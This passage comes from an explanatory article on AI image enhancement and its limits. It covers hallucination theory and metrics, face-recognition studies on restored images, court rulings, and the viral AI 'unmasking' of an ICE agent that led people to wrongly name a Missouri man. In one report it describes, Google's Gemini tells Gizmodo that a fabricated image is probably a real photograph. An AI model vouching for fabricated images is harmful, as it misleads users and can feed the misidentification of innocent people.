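With P = 1, the part in round brackets is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Its square is about 0.07, so the minimum is about 0.54. The derivation uses standard deviations where the usual definition of this gap uses variances, which appears to be a slip. Correcting it changes the values in the middle but not at the ends.

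| Perceptual gap | Minimum uncertainty, paper's formula | Minimum with variances |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (always answer with the average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0 (perfect realism) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error rises steeply towards the end in both versions. Pictures behave in much the same way. An average of the possible originals stays near the truth but looks blurred, while a realistic sample adds its own deviation to the uncertainty the blur had already caused.

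The doubling depends on the strict definition of realism, though. Blau and Michaeli only require the outputs as a whole to resemble real data, and in this example that is much cheaper. The program can multiply every estimate by √2, so that 0.6 becomes about 0.85. Over many different measurements, its answers then have a variance of 1, just like the true values, and its average squared error rises only from 0.50 to 0.59. This agrees with a general formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 and that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

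minimum squared error = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the squared error of the average, P* is the gap between the averages and real data, and P is any smaller gap the user will accept. In the example, the gap is the standard deviation of the real data minus that of the averages, so P* is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Closing this gap completely adds its square, about 0.09, to the squared error.

A program can therefore produce realistic-looking results across many inputs with only a modest loss of accuracy, even if it always gives the same result for the same input.

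### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to every program and every kind of damage that destroys information, as long as the image values are continuous and their entropy is well defined. But it only bounds the error over the whole image, so a user can't learn from it which details are wrong or whether they matter. The same amount of uncertainty could come from skin texture or from a digit on a number plate.

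Its measure of uncertainty also leaves out consistent mistakes. If a program made every nose a centimetre too long, the spread of its errors would not change. A program that always returns the same sharp face for the same input adds no uncertainty by this measure, even if the face belongs to someone else. Under the theorem, that program would have a large perceptual gap because its outputs don't vary, but a viewer who sees only one output can't notice the lack of variation.

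Cohen and colleagues tested real programs for super-resolution and inpainting, and none combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. They couldn't measure the entropy of whole images accurately, so they calculated an upper bound from how the pixel errors varied together. They also conclude that the tradeoff is harsher in images with more pixels, but this effect arises in their formula because the factor depends only on the perceptual gap divided by the number of values in the image. The same total gap is therefore a stricter requirement for a larger image.

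*Hallucination Score* also objects that entropy treats all incorrect but realistic details alike, while people find some much worse than others. It proposes measuring the invented detail in each picture directly instead.

### Comparing the reconstruction with the original

*Hallucination Score* uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to rate reconstructions. The model receives the small input image, the reconstruction, the true image and written criteria. It returns a score from 1 (severe changes) to 5 (little or no invented detail) and an explanation.

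To check the scores, the team asked 11 people to rate 276 reconstructions from three programs on the same scale. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average by an amount within the range seen among individual raters. On a larger set of 3,000 images, plain bicubic enlargement had the best score for invented detail, 4.67, but only 20 points on an automatic measure of visual quality. The three diffusion programs scored between 2.54 and 3.36 for invented detail and between 66 and 69 for quality. This fits the tradeoff, but the diffusion programs don't follow it neatly among themselves, since the one that invented the most detail also had the lowest quality of the three.

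Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, point out that a language model can make things up while looking for things that another model made up. *VHA*, from October 2026, reduces the reliance on one overall verdict by asking many narrow questions. A vision-language model first lists visible content in the original, such as objects, lettering, colours and textures, and writes a question and a short answer about each item. It then does the same for the reconstruction. For every answer, the program calculates

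support = log-probability of the answer with the picture − log-probability without it

Subtracting the second term removes the credit an answer would get just for being a common one.

The program needs questions written from both pictures, because questions about the original alone could miss added content, such as an extra person in the background. For the stolen bass from Auckland, a question about the brand on the original headstock has the answer "Fender". If its support is 3 in the original and −1 in the reconstruction, the drop of 4 counts as lost content. A question written from the reconstruction has the answer "Squier". If its support is 3 in the reconstruction and −1 in the original, the drop counts as added content. The program subtracts a margin of 0.5 from each added-content drop to ignore small differences, so this one counts as 3.5. It then averages the two groups of drops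 separately and adds the averages.

For the human comparison, the *VHA* team ran six super-resolution programs on 90 photographs, which gave 540 pairs of originals and reconstructions. Two hundred people rated how much each reconstruction had lost, altered or invented, and each pair received about 20 ratings. The team told them to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the reconstructions matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

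| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LPIPS, a common measure of visual similarity | 0.08 |
| PSNR, pixel accuracy | 0.16 |
| CLIP, similarity of image content | 0.28 |
| Vision-language model asked for a rating directly | 0.50 |
| The same model with *Hallucination Score*'s instructions | 0.54 |
| *VHA* | 0.62 |
| VHA+, a small model trained to predict *VHA*'s scores | 0.66 |

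The comparison with *Hallucination Score* isn't quite like for like, because the team ran that method's instructions on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL, instead of GPT-4o. A correlation of 0.62 also allows for substantial error on a single picture. VHA+ is more practical than the full method because it takes 17 milliseconds per pair instead of 101 seconds.

Human judgment is an uncertain standard for identifying invented detail. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark the invented regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

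Both teams also used their findings to train better programs, and the results suggest that current programs haven't reached the theoretical limit. The *VHA* team trained a super-resolution program to lower its VHA+ score while keeping visual quality high. On one set of real photographs, the VHA score fell from 1.02 to 0.95 (lower is better), the quality score rose from 70.0 to 71.0, and PSNR rose from 23.8 to 24.3. The PSNR gain is the most convincing of the three because PSNR was not an added training goal. When the *Hallucination Score* team did something similar with the program SeeSR, its score improved from 2.99 to 3.85 and visual quality rose slightly, but PSNR fell from 23.7 to 23.0.

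*Hallucination Score* and *VHA* both need the true image, so neither works for someone who has only one blurred photograph of a suspect. Good laboratory results may help that person choose a program, but they don't show which parts of the reconstructed face the program invented.

### Checks that work without the original

Kim and colleagues trained a detector to find invented detail using only the input and the reconstruction. They first planted realistic errors in reconstructed brain scans, so they knew where each error was. Some errors contradicted the input, and others were consistent with it. The detector's chance of ranking a picture with invented detail above one without was 0.91 for errors that contradicted the input and 0.77 for consistent ones (guessing would give 0.5). On real outputs from three restoration programs, it was 0.73. Consistent errors are harder to find because shrinking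 the reconstruction still reproduces the input. The detector was trained only on brain scans, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work on faces.

Another approach marks the parts of a picture that a user can trust. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, run a program several times on the same picture and measure how much each area varies. They do the same with other photographs whose originals they have, and look for a threshold of variation. Areas that vary less than the threshold are trusted, and the worst error in them must stay, on average, below a limit that the user chooses. The threshold can then be applied to a new picture without its original.

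The guarantee holds only on average over many pictures, so it may fail for any one of them. It also assumes that the new picture comes from the same kind of source as the calibration photographs. In Adame and colleagues' experiments, those included landscapes, buildings and food, so a threshold set on them isn't guaranteed to work for a face from a security camera. If half of the calibration photographs were already in the program's training data, the guaranteed limit on the error roughly doubles. A cautious threshold can also mark a large area of the picture as untrusted, as it did in some of the team's examples. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical images, where poor estimates of the error caused too much of the image to be marked as untrusted.

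Even without calibration, variation between runs can help show where a reconstruction is less accurate. *FixAnything* (2026) ran its program, which cleans up computer-generated views of real scenes, five times with different random starts. The typical error was about 13 grey levels out of 255 in the quarter of pixels that varied least between runs, and about 49 in the quarter that varied most.

But low variation doesn't prove that a detail is real. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that a program will invent small details if its outputs fit the input but are too similar to one another. They therefore look at how far apart the possible originals are, rather than one program's outputs. The hair pixel could originally have been 28 or 228, so any single answer is at least 100 away from one of those values, even if a program gives the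 same answer every time.

For whole images, Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of realistic pictures for those that could have produced the input, and measure the largest difference between them. This doesn't require the true image, but it does need a suitable collection and a good description of the damage. Their tests used handwritten digits, MRI scans and satellite images, for which researchers either created the damage themselves or knew the instrument well. A user with a picture from an unknown camera would have to estimate the blur before calculating how much it could hide.

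## Enhanced images in police work and in court

Police with a blurred picture of a face usually want to identify the person. They can show the picture to people who might know them, or give it to face-recognition software, which compares it with photographs of known people. An AI tool can sharpen the picture before either step. Most research on whether sharpening helps has tested face-recognition software rather than people.

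### How software compares faces

A face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for two pictures of one person and different for pictures of two people. ArcFace, a widely used program, produces 512 numbers per face. If the lists are treated as arrows a and b, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

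The score runs from -1 to 1, and arrows that point the same way score 1. It isn't a probability, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the pictures show the same person.

To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the program declares a match. The false match rate is how often it declares two different people to be the same, and the non-match rate is how often it declares two pictures of one person to be different people. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, measured this for their own program on BRIAR, a collection of low-quality video clips that the program had to match with clear photographs:

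| False match rate | Non-match rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.01% | 57.6% |

Police searches need a very low false match rate because they involve so many comparisons. According to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), researchers test programs at rates as low as one in a million. Even at that rate, a search through ten million photographs would produce ten false matches on average.

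The rate of false matches also differs between groups. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) tested a compact face recognition program on undamaged pictures, with one threshold for everyone. The program falsely matched 0.74% of the pairs of African faces, 0.37% of the Indian, 0.27% of the Asian and 0.07% of the Caucasian ones. The last figure is about two pairs in 3,000, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but African faces had the highest rate at every resolution reported. Training the program on small, blurred faces made it more accurate on average but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

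### Does enhancement help the software?

The most optimistic result comes from *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the University of Bradford and Dubai Police. The team took two photographs each of 3,000 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection, and damaged one of each pair in seven ways, including blur, heavy compression and shrinking. A diffusion model, prompted to produce sharp features and keep the person's identity, then restored the damaged photograph, and the face recognition model ArcFace compared the result with the person's other photograph. Overall accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. For blurred pictures it rose from 4.8% to 90.5%, and for heavily compressed ones from 4.8% to 52.4%.

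These figures show how often ArcFace accepted a true match. The study's 24,000 comparisons are all accounted for by the one original and seven damaged versions for each of 3,000 people, so none were between different people. A tool that made all faces look more alike could also raise the scores of true pairs, and this test wouldn't detect that. Ugail and colleagues report that 98.1% of declared matches were correct after enhancement, but they don't explain which comparisons could have produced a false match, and they give no false match rate.

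The percentages for each type of damage may come from as few as 21 pictures per type. Every one is a multiple of 1/21 (4.8% is 1/21, 52.4% is 11/21 and 90.5% is 19/21), which would be very unlikely with 3,000 comparisons per type. If each figure does come from only 21 pictures, the true success rate for shrunken pictures, reported as 71.4%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

Two earlier studies were less encouraging. Norman and Farid (2024), in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, tried 12 enhancement methods with two recognition programs, on both real and synthetic faces. Their later work sums up the finding: better-looking pictures did not reliably lead to better recognition, and enhancement could add flaws, some of them invisible to people, that made it worse. (Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab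 and field environments* credits them with a conclusion that actually comes from the next study.)

*The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024) blurred 100 faces and restored them with four commercial tools. Three commercial recognition systems then compared the blurred and restored versions with the originals, and the restored versions scored lower than the blurred ones. However, the test favors the blurred versions because they are copies of the original photographs, with the same pose, light and expression. Police have to match a picture with a different photograph of the person.

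Norman and Farid (2025) ran the fullest test in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* They gave the software six-picture lineups modelled on the ones police show to witnesses. Each lineup contained another picture of the person to be identified and five pictures of the people the software rated most similar to them. The program passed if it gave the right picture the highest similarity score. ArcFace passed 89.5% of the time, and FaceNet, an older program, passed 73.0% of the time.

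They then processed the lineup pictures with tools that turn a face to the front, fill in covered parts or sharpen the features. ArcFace's accuracy fell to 77.8% with the best two-step combination and to 43.4% with NextFace, a tool that rebuilds the face as a 3D model. FaceNet's fell to 68.7% and 25.0%.

Restoration did help with some lineups, though. After the two-step treatment, ArcFace passed 9,749 (31.9%) of the 30,535 lineups it had previously failed. Any change to the images would probably have produced some of this improvement, since many failures were near misses and picking one of six pictures at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. But the result suggests that restoring only the difficult cases might help, so Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict failures. They report that ArcFace was 92.8% accurate with this selective approach.

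That figure looks like a best case. Restoring every failed lineup and no successful one would give almost exactly the same result, because 89.5 + 10.5 × 0.319 is about 92.8. In the run where the classifier chose which lineups to restore, it flagged 3,470, of which 3,178 had failed. Restoration corrected 221 of the failed lineups but introduced errors in 31 of the 292 that had been correct. The net gain was 190 lineups, or about 0.4 percentage points on a test set of 48,965.

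With no enhancement, the right picture was among ArcFace's top two in 94.7% of the lineups. An investigator would therefore find more of the right people by simply also checking the second candidate than by restoring pictures, even in the best case for restoration.

### Why the studies disagree

A test by Luevano and colleagues helps explain the conflict because it used faces that were small when the camera recorded them. They put a super-resolution program in front of a strong recognition program and used the two to search TinyFace, a collection of such pictures. The table compares their test with the other two.

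| | Ugail and colleagues | Norman and Farid (2025) | Luevano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 3,000 people, two photographs each | 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people | Small faces from TinyFace |
| Damage | Added by software, often severe | Whatever the photographs already had | Real |
| What the tool enhanced | The damaged picture | The pictures in the lineup | The small picture |
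| Test | Does the program accept a true match? | Does the right person beat five look-alikes? | Is the right person first in a gallery of about 157,000? |
| Accuracy without enhancement | 29.1% | 89.5% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy with enhancement | 84.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% |

The effect of restoration depends heavily on how well the program did with the unrestored pictures. In the Bradford and Dubai test, it had failed on nearly all of the blurred and compressed pictures, so restoration could break few correct matches. In the lineups, it had already succeeded about nine times in ten, so there were many more correct matches to break than wrong ones to fix. Small errors also mattered more in the lineups because they included look-alikes. A restored face can be similar enough to the right person to pass a threshold and still be more similar to somebody else.

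Damage added by software may be easier to undo than real damage. Luevano and colleagues trained a program to convert small images of faces into a form that a face recognition program could handle better. It raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 81.2% on faces shrunk by software, but on faces that real cameras had captured small, it lowered the share of correct first guesses from 54.5% to 52.3%. The team attributes this mainly to the blur, noise and compression of real cameras, which simple shrinking doesn't reproduce.

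Their super-resolution program was a small network, so a large diffusion model might do better on the same faces. None of these studies tested such a model on real surveillance pictures. The closest evidence is one example in NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a guidance document for people who run face searches. A search with the original security-camera picture returned the right person's mugshot with a low score. After an AI tool enlarged and sharpened the picture, the right person no longer appeared among the candidates. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes.

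### Recognising a face without redrawing it

The claim in PULSE's model card that face recognition from blurry images is impossible is too strong. Software can choose among known people without reconstructing the missing pixels. Choosing one of 530 people takes about as much information as nine yes-or-no answers provide, while a portrait of the size PULSE generates has more than three million colour values.

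Four years before PULSE came out, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) showed in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* that a neural network could often identify people in pixelated photographs. They reduced photographs of 530 celebrities to 14 by 14 blocks, fewer than the 16 by 16 pixels PULSE started from. They then trained a network on some of the pixelated photographs and tested it on others. It named the right celebrity 57.6% of the time, against 0.19% for random guessing, and had the right name among its first five guesses 72.2% of the time. A similar network got 75.5% right on the unpixelated photographs, so pixelation had left most of the information the network could use.

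In another test with 40 people, the pictures were reduced to about 6 by 7 blocks, and the network still identified 96% correctly. That set was small, with two test pictures per person. The networks also trained on about 115 pictures of each celebrity, pixelated in exactly the same way as the test pictures, an advantage police usually lack. Every face belonged to somebody on the list, so the network never had to reject an unknown person.

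Newer programs don't need such training on each person. TinyFace's pictures average 20 by 16 pixels, about the size of PULSE's input, according to *Optimizing Genetic Algorithms with Multilayer Perceptron Networks for Enhancing TinyFace Recognition* (2025). Narayan and Patel's program put the right person first 76.2% of the time, and *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) reports 76.0%. Neither program redraws the face before trying to identify it. Narayan and Patel note that earlier researchers tried super-resolution before recognition, and that later work found it could change the person's apparent identity.

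All these results depend on the true person being on the list. If that person is missing, a program that must always return its best candidate will return an innocent person, and police don't know in advance whether the true person is on the list.

Accuracy is much lower in tests where the person searched for may not be on the list. Narayan and Patel also matched faces from surveillance videos with faces from other surveillance videos. The program's first guess was right 44.8% of the time when the person was always on the list. They then set the threshold so that only 1% of searches for people who weren't on the list produced a match. At that setting, the program found 14.9% of the people who were on it.

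Suppose police run 1,000 such searches and 200 of the people are in the database. The program will find about 30 of them and return a wrong person for about 8 of the other 800, so roughly one match in five is false. If only 50 of the people are in the database, it will find about 7 and return a wrong person for 9 or 10 of the other 950, so more than half of the matches are false, although the program and its threshold haven't changed.

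Luevano and colleagues found that, with a fixed threshold, their programs missed more than 90% of true matches when the faces were 14 pixels across or smaller. The results with celebrities are consistent with this, since picking the best of 530 names is much easier than deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

Facial recognition is also less accurate when the candidates look alike. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, used computer-generated faces to vary the similarity while keeping everything else the same. FaceNet picked the right face out of six 94.9% of the time when the other five were less similar, but only 75.5% of the time when they were the closest look-alikes in the set. A bigger database contains more look-alikes, so a search through millions of photographs is likely to resemble the harder test.

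Additional real images can help both people and software identify someone. Lab Manager's *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects* describes a study in which people compared a clear photograph with either one pixelated image or an average of several. They were significantly more accurate with the average, and so were two recognition programs, including a commercial system common in forensic work.

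### Sharpened pictures of two killings

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The FBI published grainy surveillance pictures of a suspect and asked the public for help. Within hours, people on social media ran the pictures through AI tools and shared crisp portraits of a man's face. A sheriff's office in Utah posted one of them. It later added a disclaimer about the use of AI but left the picture up.

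After police arrested a suspect, his mugshot didn't match the sharpened portrait, and some people took this as a sign that police had the wrong man. But an AI tool had largely made up the portrait's features, so the two faces were likely to differ even if the arrested man was the one in the original picture.

Here the enhanced face produced a false non-match. A witness who knows a suspect may look at the sharpened portrait and decide that it shows somebody else. This can damage an investigation just as much as the error people usually worry about, in which an enhanced face incriminates somebody who happens to resemble it.

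The same thing happened with an enlarged still of Ghislaine Maxwell from a distant, low-quality video of her deposition. Documentary magazine reports that people compared the still with other photographs and claimed that the woman in the video wasn't Maxwell. Hany Farid, the forensics researcher behind several of the studies above, thought the differences probably came from both invented detail and optical distortion. Even in genuine photographs, a face's proportions can vary with the camera's distance and lens.

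In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Somebody used AI to sharpen a frame from a bystander's video of the shooting, and the resulting image, in which one of the agents had no head, spread widely. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a Senate speech, and his office later said that staff hadn't realised it was altered.

A careful viewer can spot a missing head without the original. But the public argument over the shooting was partly about what Pretti had in his hands, and a tool that can remove a head can also change the outline of a small object. That error would look ordinary, so a viewer would have to check the image against the video, which in this case existed in several versions from different angles.

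### The case for enhancement as a lead

Supporters of enhancement can accept most of these results and still argue that it is useful at the start of an investigation. A lead only has to give police somewhere to look, and they can test it against phone records, alibis or fingerprints. Norman, Agarwal and Farid argue similarly about face recognition in general. They say more false matches may be acceptable in an early search if fewer true ones are missed, but trial evidence should meet a much stricter standard.

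Police can also search with the original image first and try an enhanced copy only if that search fails, so the second search can't remove anyone from the first list of candidates. The 9,749 rescued lineups show that a changed picture sometimes brings the right person to the top.

Some researchers want to go further and produce new pictures for witnesses. In *TeLL-Me what you can't see*, Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues (2025) enhance poor photographs of wanted or missing people, have an AI model describe the person, and generate new portraits from the description and the photograph. An older-looking version of somebody missing for 20 years could be useful, and viewers would probably understand that it was a guess. However, the enhancement step added little. One model described traits such as age and hair colour with 84.4% accuracy from the original photographs and between 81.6% and 85.1%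 from the enhanced ones.

The reply is that a false lead does harm, and that later checks may be less independent than they seem. The NIST guidance warns that AI enhancement can put impostors with high scores into the search results. The search picks such a person out of a large database because of a resemblance. If police then show that person's photograph to a witness, the witness may recognise the same resemblance, and the search and the identification will appear to confirm each other while sharing one error. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines this situation with six-photograph lineups in which the supposed suspect is a look-alike from a large search.

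Enhancement makes the problem worse if investigators compare the candidate with the sharpened picture, because its invented details may match the candidate's face by chance. Investigators can also generate several versions and keep the one that leads to a promising name. The guidance therefore calls for "extreme caution" and says that any decision about a possible match must be based on a comparison with the original image.

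This rule limits the benefit as well as the harm. If the original is too poor for an examiner to compare with the candidate's photograph, it can't confirm a lead from the enhanced copy, and police need another kind of evidence. The argument for using enhanced images to generate leads is therefore strongest where such evidence is easy to get and a mistaken inquiry would do little harm to the person investigated, and weak where police have little evidence besides a face match before an arrest.

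### What courts accept

The best-known American ruling on enhanced images came in the case of Joshua Puloka, whom prosecutors in Washington state had charged with killing three people in a shooting at a bar near Seattle in 2021. Puloka said he had acted in self-defence, and his lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a video editor had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Judge Leroy McCullough of the King County Superior Court refused to admit the AI-enhanced video. Washington's courts require new scientific methods to be generally accepted by the relevant experts, and he found that forensic video analysts hadn't accepted this one. An expert for the prosecution had testified that the enhanced video contained about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that no forensic expert had reviewed the method that produced them. The judge wrote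 that the software uses "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

The judge also concluded that the video could confuse the issues, interfere with the eyewitness testimony and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. The decision is persuasive, but it doesn't bind other judges because it comes from a trial court. It also leaves room for a different result if forensic experts come to accept a particular tool for a particular task.

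In that case an expert witness presented the video, so the judge could examine the method under the rules for expert testimony. But a party could offer AI output without an expert to question. The committee that drafts the US Federal Rules of Evidence proposed Rule 707 to cover such evidence, and invited public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the published draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony, which means it must help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods applied reliably. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

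Rule 707 is not in force, and under the normal timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before December 2027. If it did take effect, courts would have to decide when a processed photograph becomes machine-generated evidence, because almost every phone processes its pictures automatically. That decision would be easy for a face enlarged from 16 pixels across to 1,024, but harder for a zoomed photo that the phone had sharpened.

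According to the NIST guidance, current standards for facial examiners already require them to base a final opinion on the original image, however good the enhanced one looks. Norman and Farid (2025) also want any use of automatic restoration documented, including the model, its settings and the stage at which police applied it, so that courts and auditors know software has altered the picture. The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder has called for clearer standards for video evidence in general and for training to help judges assess it.

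Some errors would be easy to expose if police kept the original image and recorded the tool's settings. A defence expert could then rerun the tool from several random starting points and show the jury how much the face changes.

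## Removing a mask from a photographed face

When asked to remove a mask from a photographed face, AI tools invent a mouth by inpainting the covered region. The invented mouth can't be checked against the photograph, as it could be if the face were only blurred.

### How inpainting fills the gap

Most current inpainting programs are diffusion models, and they learn from complete photographs. During training, the program covers part of a face and mixes random noise into the picture. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula:

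noisy picture = √ᾱ × original + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At 0.64, for example, the program keeps 0.8 of each original value and adds 0.6 times a random number. The network then has to estimate the noise from the noisy picture, the visible part of the face and a map of the covered region. When ᾱ is close to 0, the noisy picture contains almost nothing of the original mouth. The network can then reduce its error only by learning which kinds of mouth tend to go with which eyes, cheeks and skin.

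With a real masked face, there is no original mouth to mix in. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are*, describe the usual procedure, which works like this:

1. The user or the program marks the region to replace, and the program discards every pixel in it, including the cloth.
2. The program compresses the visible part into a smaller grid of numbers and fills a second grid with random noise.
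3. The network receives both grids, the map of the covered region and the user's request in words. It estimates the noise and removes some of it.
4. The program repeats this until the noise is gone, then turns the finished grid back into a picture.

The visible part of the face and the request limit what the network is likely to draw. The upper half of a face gives clues to age, sex, skin tone and the width of the jaw, and a request for a smile will usually produce one. The random noise the network starts from determines the rest, so different noise gives a different mouth. Santos and colleagues note that standard diffusion models often drift towards an average face because they have no explicit way to represent who the person is.

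How much the visible part of a face reveals depends on what the mask covers. Santos and colleagues covered the eyes, nose or mouth in photographs of celebrities and used face-recognition software to compare each picture with the uncovered original. Covering the eyes reduced the similarity most and covering the mouth reduced it least. A medical mask usually covers the nose and mouth but leaves the eyes, the most distinctive of the three, visible.

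The image editors in chatbots may also redraw parts of the picture that the mask never covered.

### The unmasked agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed 37-year-old Renee Good in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent kept his mask on. Users on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him. Within hours, pictures of a bare-faced man in the agent's gear were circulating, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026).

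The pictures differed from one another. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, examined one for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that showed the man holding a phone in one hand and pointing with the other. In other versions he was smiling or had both hands on the phone, so the tools had changed more than the mask.

Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a post on X whose caption explained that the user had asked Grok to remove the mask, but anyone could copy the picture without the caption. Another post presented a version of the picture as the real agent and asked, "Has anyone seen this guy?" A Facebook post asked readers to help identify the man and call the Minneapolis police. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reported that one post with a fake picture drew more than a million views. When Gizmodo asked Google's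 Gemini about one of the fakes, the chatbot said it was probably a real photograph.

By that night, people were also wrongly naming the agent as Steve Grove. The Minnesota Star Tribune and other news outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. A gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, named Steven Grove woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. Misbar (2026), another fact-checking outlet, reported that the Star Tribune and its publisher, who is also named Steve Grove, became targets of online hatred too.

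It is still uncertain how the name became attached to the picture. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, write that it came from a reverse image search with the unmasked picture. Gizmodo also wrote that people had apparently run the fakes through face recognition, but suggested that the claim might have started with the publisher's name. NPR called the origin unclear. Tuquero noticed that the gun-shop owner resembled the man in the AI pictures, which fits the search explanation, since a search returns people who look like the picture. If that is what happened, the search matched him to a face that Grok had partly made up. Anyone who then compared Grove's photographs with the picture would have seen the same likeness and could have mistaken it for confirmation.

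People tried again a month later with even less information. On February 10, the FBI released doorbell footage of an armed figure at the Arizona home of Nancy Guthrie, the missing mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie. The newsletter article *Computer, Enhance* says a ski mask completely hid the figure's face. Users on X ran the footage through AI anyway, and Gizmodo reproduced Grok images that supposedly showed the suspect.

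### How close the reconstructions come

After the Minneapolis case, Cooper and Farid tested how well the tools reconstruct a face when the true face is known. They used photographs of 400 people, half of them women, with equal numbers of Black, white, East Asian and South Asian faces. They removed everything below about the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to return the full face. Grok had no programming interface for editing images, so they used its website and tested only 80 of the faces.

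They also collected news photographs of 91 US senators wearing Covid masks and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the faces underneath. They then used ArcFace to score how similar each reconstruction was to the senator's official portrait. For reference, they scored ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person, pairs of strangers, and 63 pairs of celebrities known for looking alike.

| Pair of faces | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
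|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Original and Gemini's version, lower half removed | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Original and Grok's version, lower half removed | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version, lower half removed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's unmasked version | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's unmasked version | 0.38 | 0.09 |
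| Celebrity look-alikes | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Strangers of the same sex and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The reconstructions are far closer to the right person than a stranger is, and closer than a celebrity look-alike, so Gizmodo exaggerated when it called an AI unmasking about as useful as a random photo from the internet. The visible half of a face contains information about who someone is, and much of it remains in the output.

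In the test with 400 faces, a match doesn't show that the tool drew the right mouth. The upper half of each reconstruction came from the same photograph that ArcFace compared it with, so the eyes, pose and lighting could match even if the mouth was wrong. To find out what the invented half contributes to the score, a researcher would also have to score the masked pictures without any reconstruction.

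The senators are a more realistic test, because their portraits and news photographs were taken on different days. A fitted mask also gives some idea of the shape underneath, which a cropped photograph doesn't. Even so, Gemini's average was much lower than on the cropped faces. Cooper and Farid attribute the lower scores to differences in pose, lighting and facial hair between the two photographs. Those differences would also lower the score of an unmasked news photograph, so the tools aren't responsible for the whole gap between about 0.4 and 0.71.

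ChatGPT and Gemini scored lower on women's faces than on men's. Race affected their scores in different ways. ChatGPT did best on South Asian faces, and Gemini did worst on East Asian faces, by about 0.04.

Chance had a larger effect on the scores. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT remove the mask from one senator's photo 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. A search program that required a score of 0.40 would have rejected all of Gemini's versions and accepted only some of ChatGPT's. The scores from one tool explained only 18% of the variation in the scores from the other, so a senator who was easy for one tool was not necessarily easy for the other.

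### Missing the right person and finding the wrong one

Cooper and Farid report similarity scores but don't set a threshold for a match. If the senators' scores follow bell curves, ArcFace would fail to match about 6% of the unmasked pictures with the right portrait at a threshold of 0.2, and about 53% at 0.4, with ChatGPT's and Gemini's results combined. Two ordinary photographs of the same person would almost never fail to match at either threshold.

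The 6% non-match rate counts only failures to recognise the right person. It doesn't include searches that match the invented face with somebody else, an error that would explain what happened to Steven Grove. Cooper and Farid didn't search a large database with their reconstructions, so their study doesn't measure how often such false matches happen.

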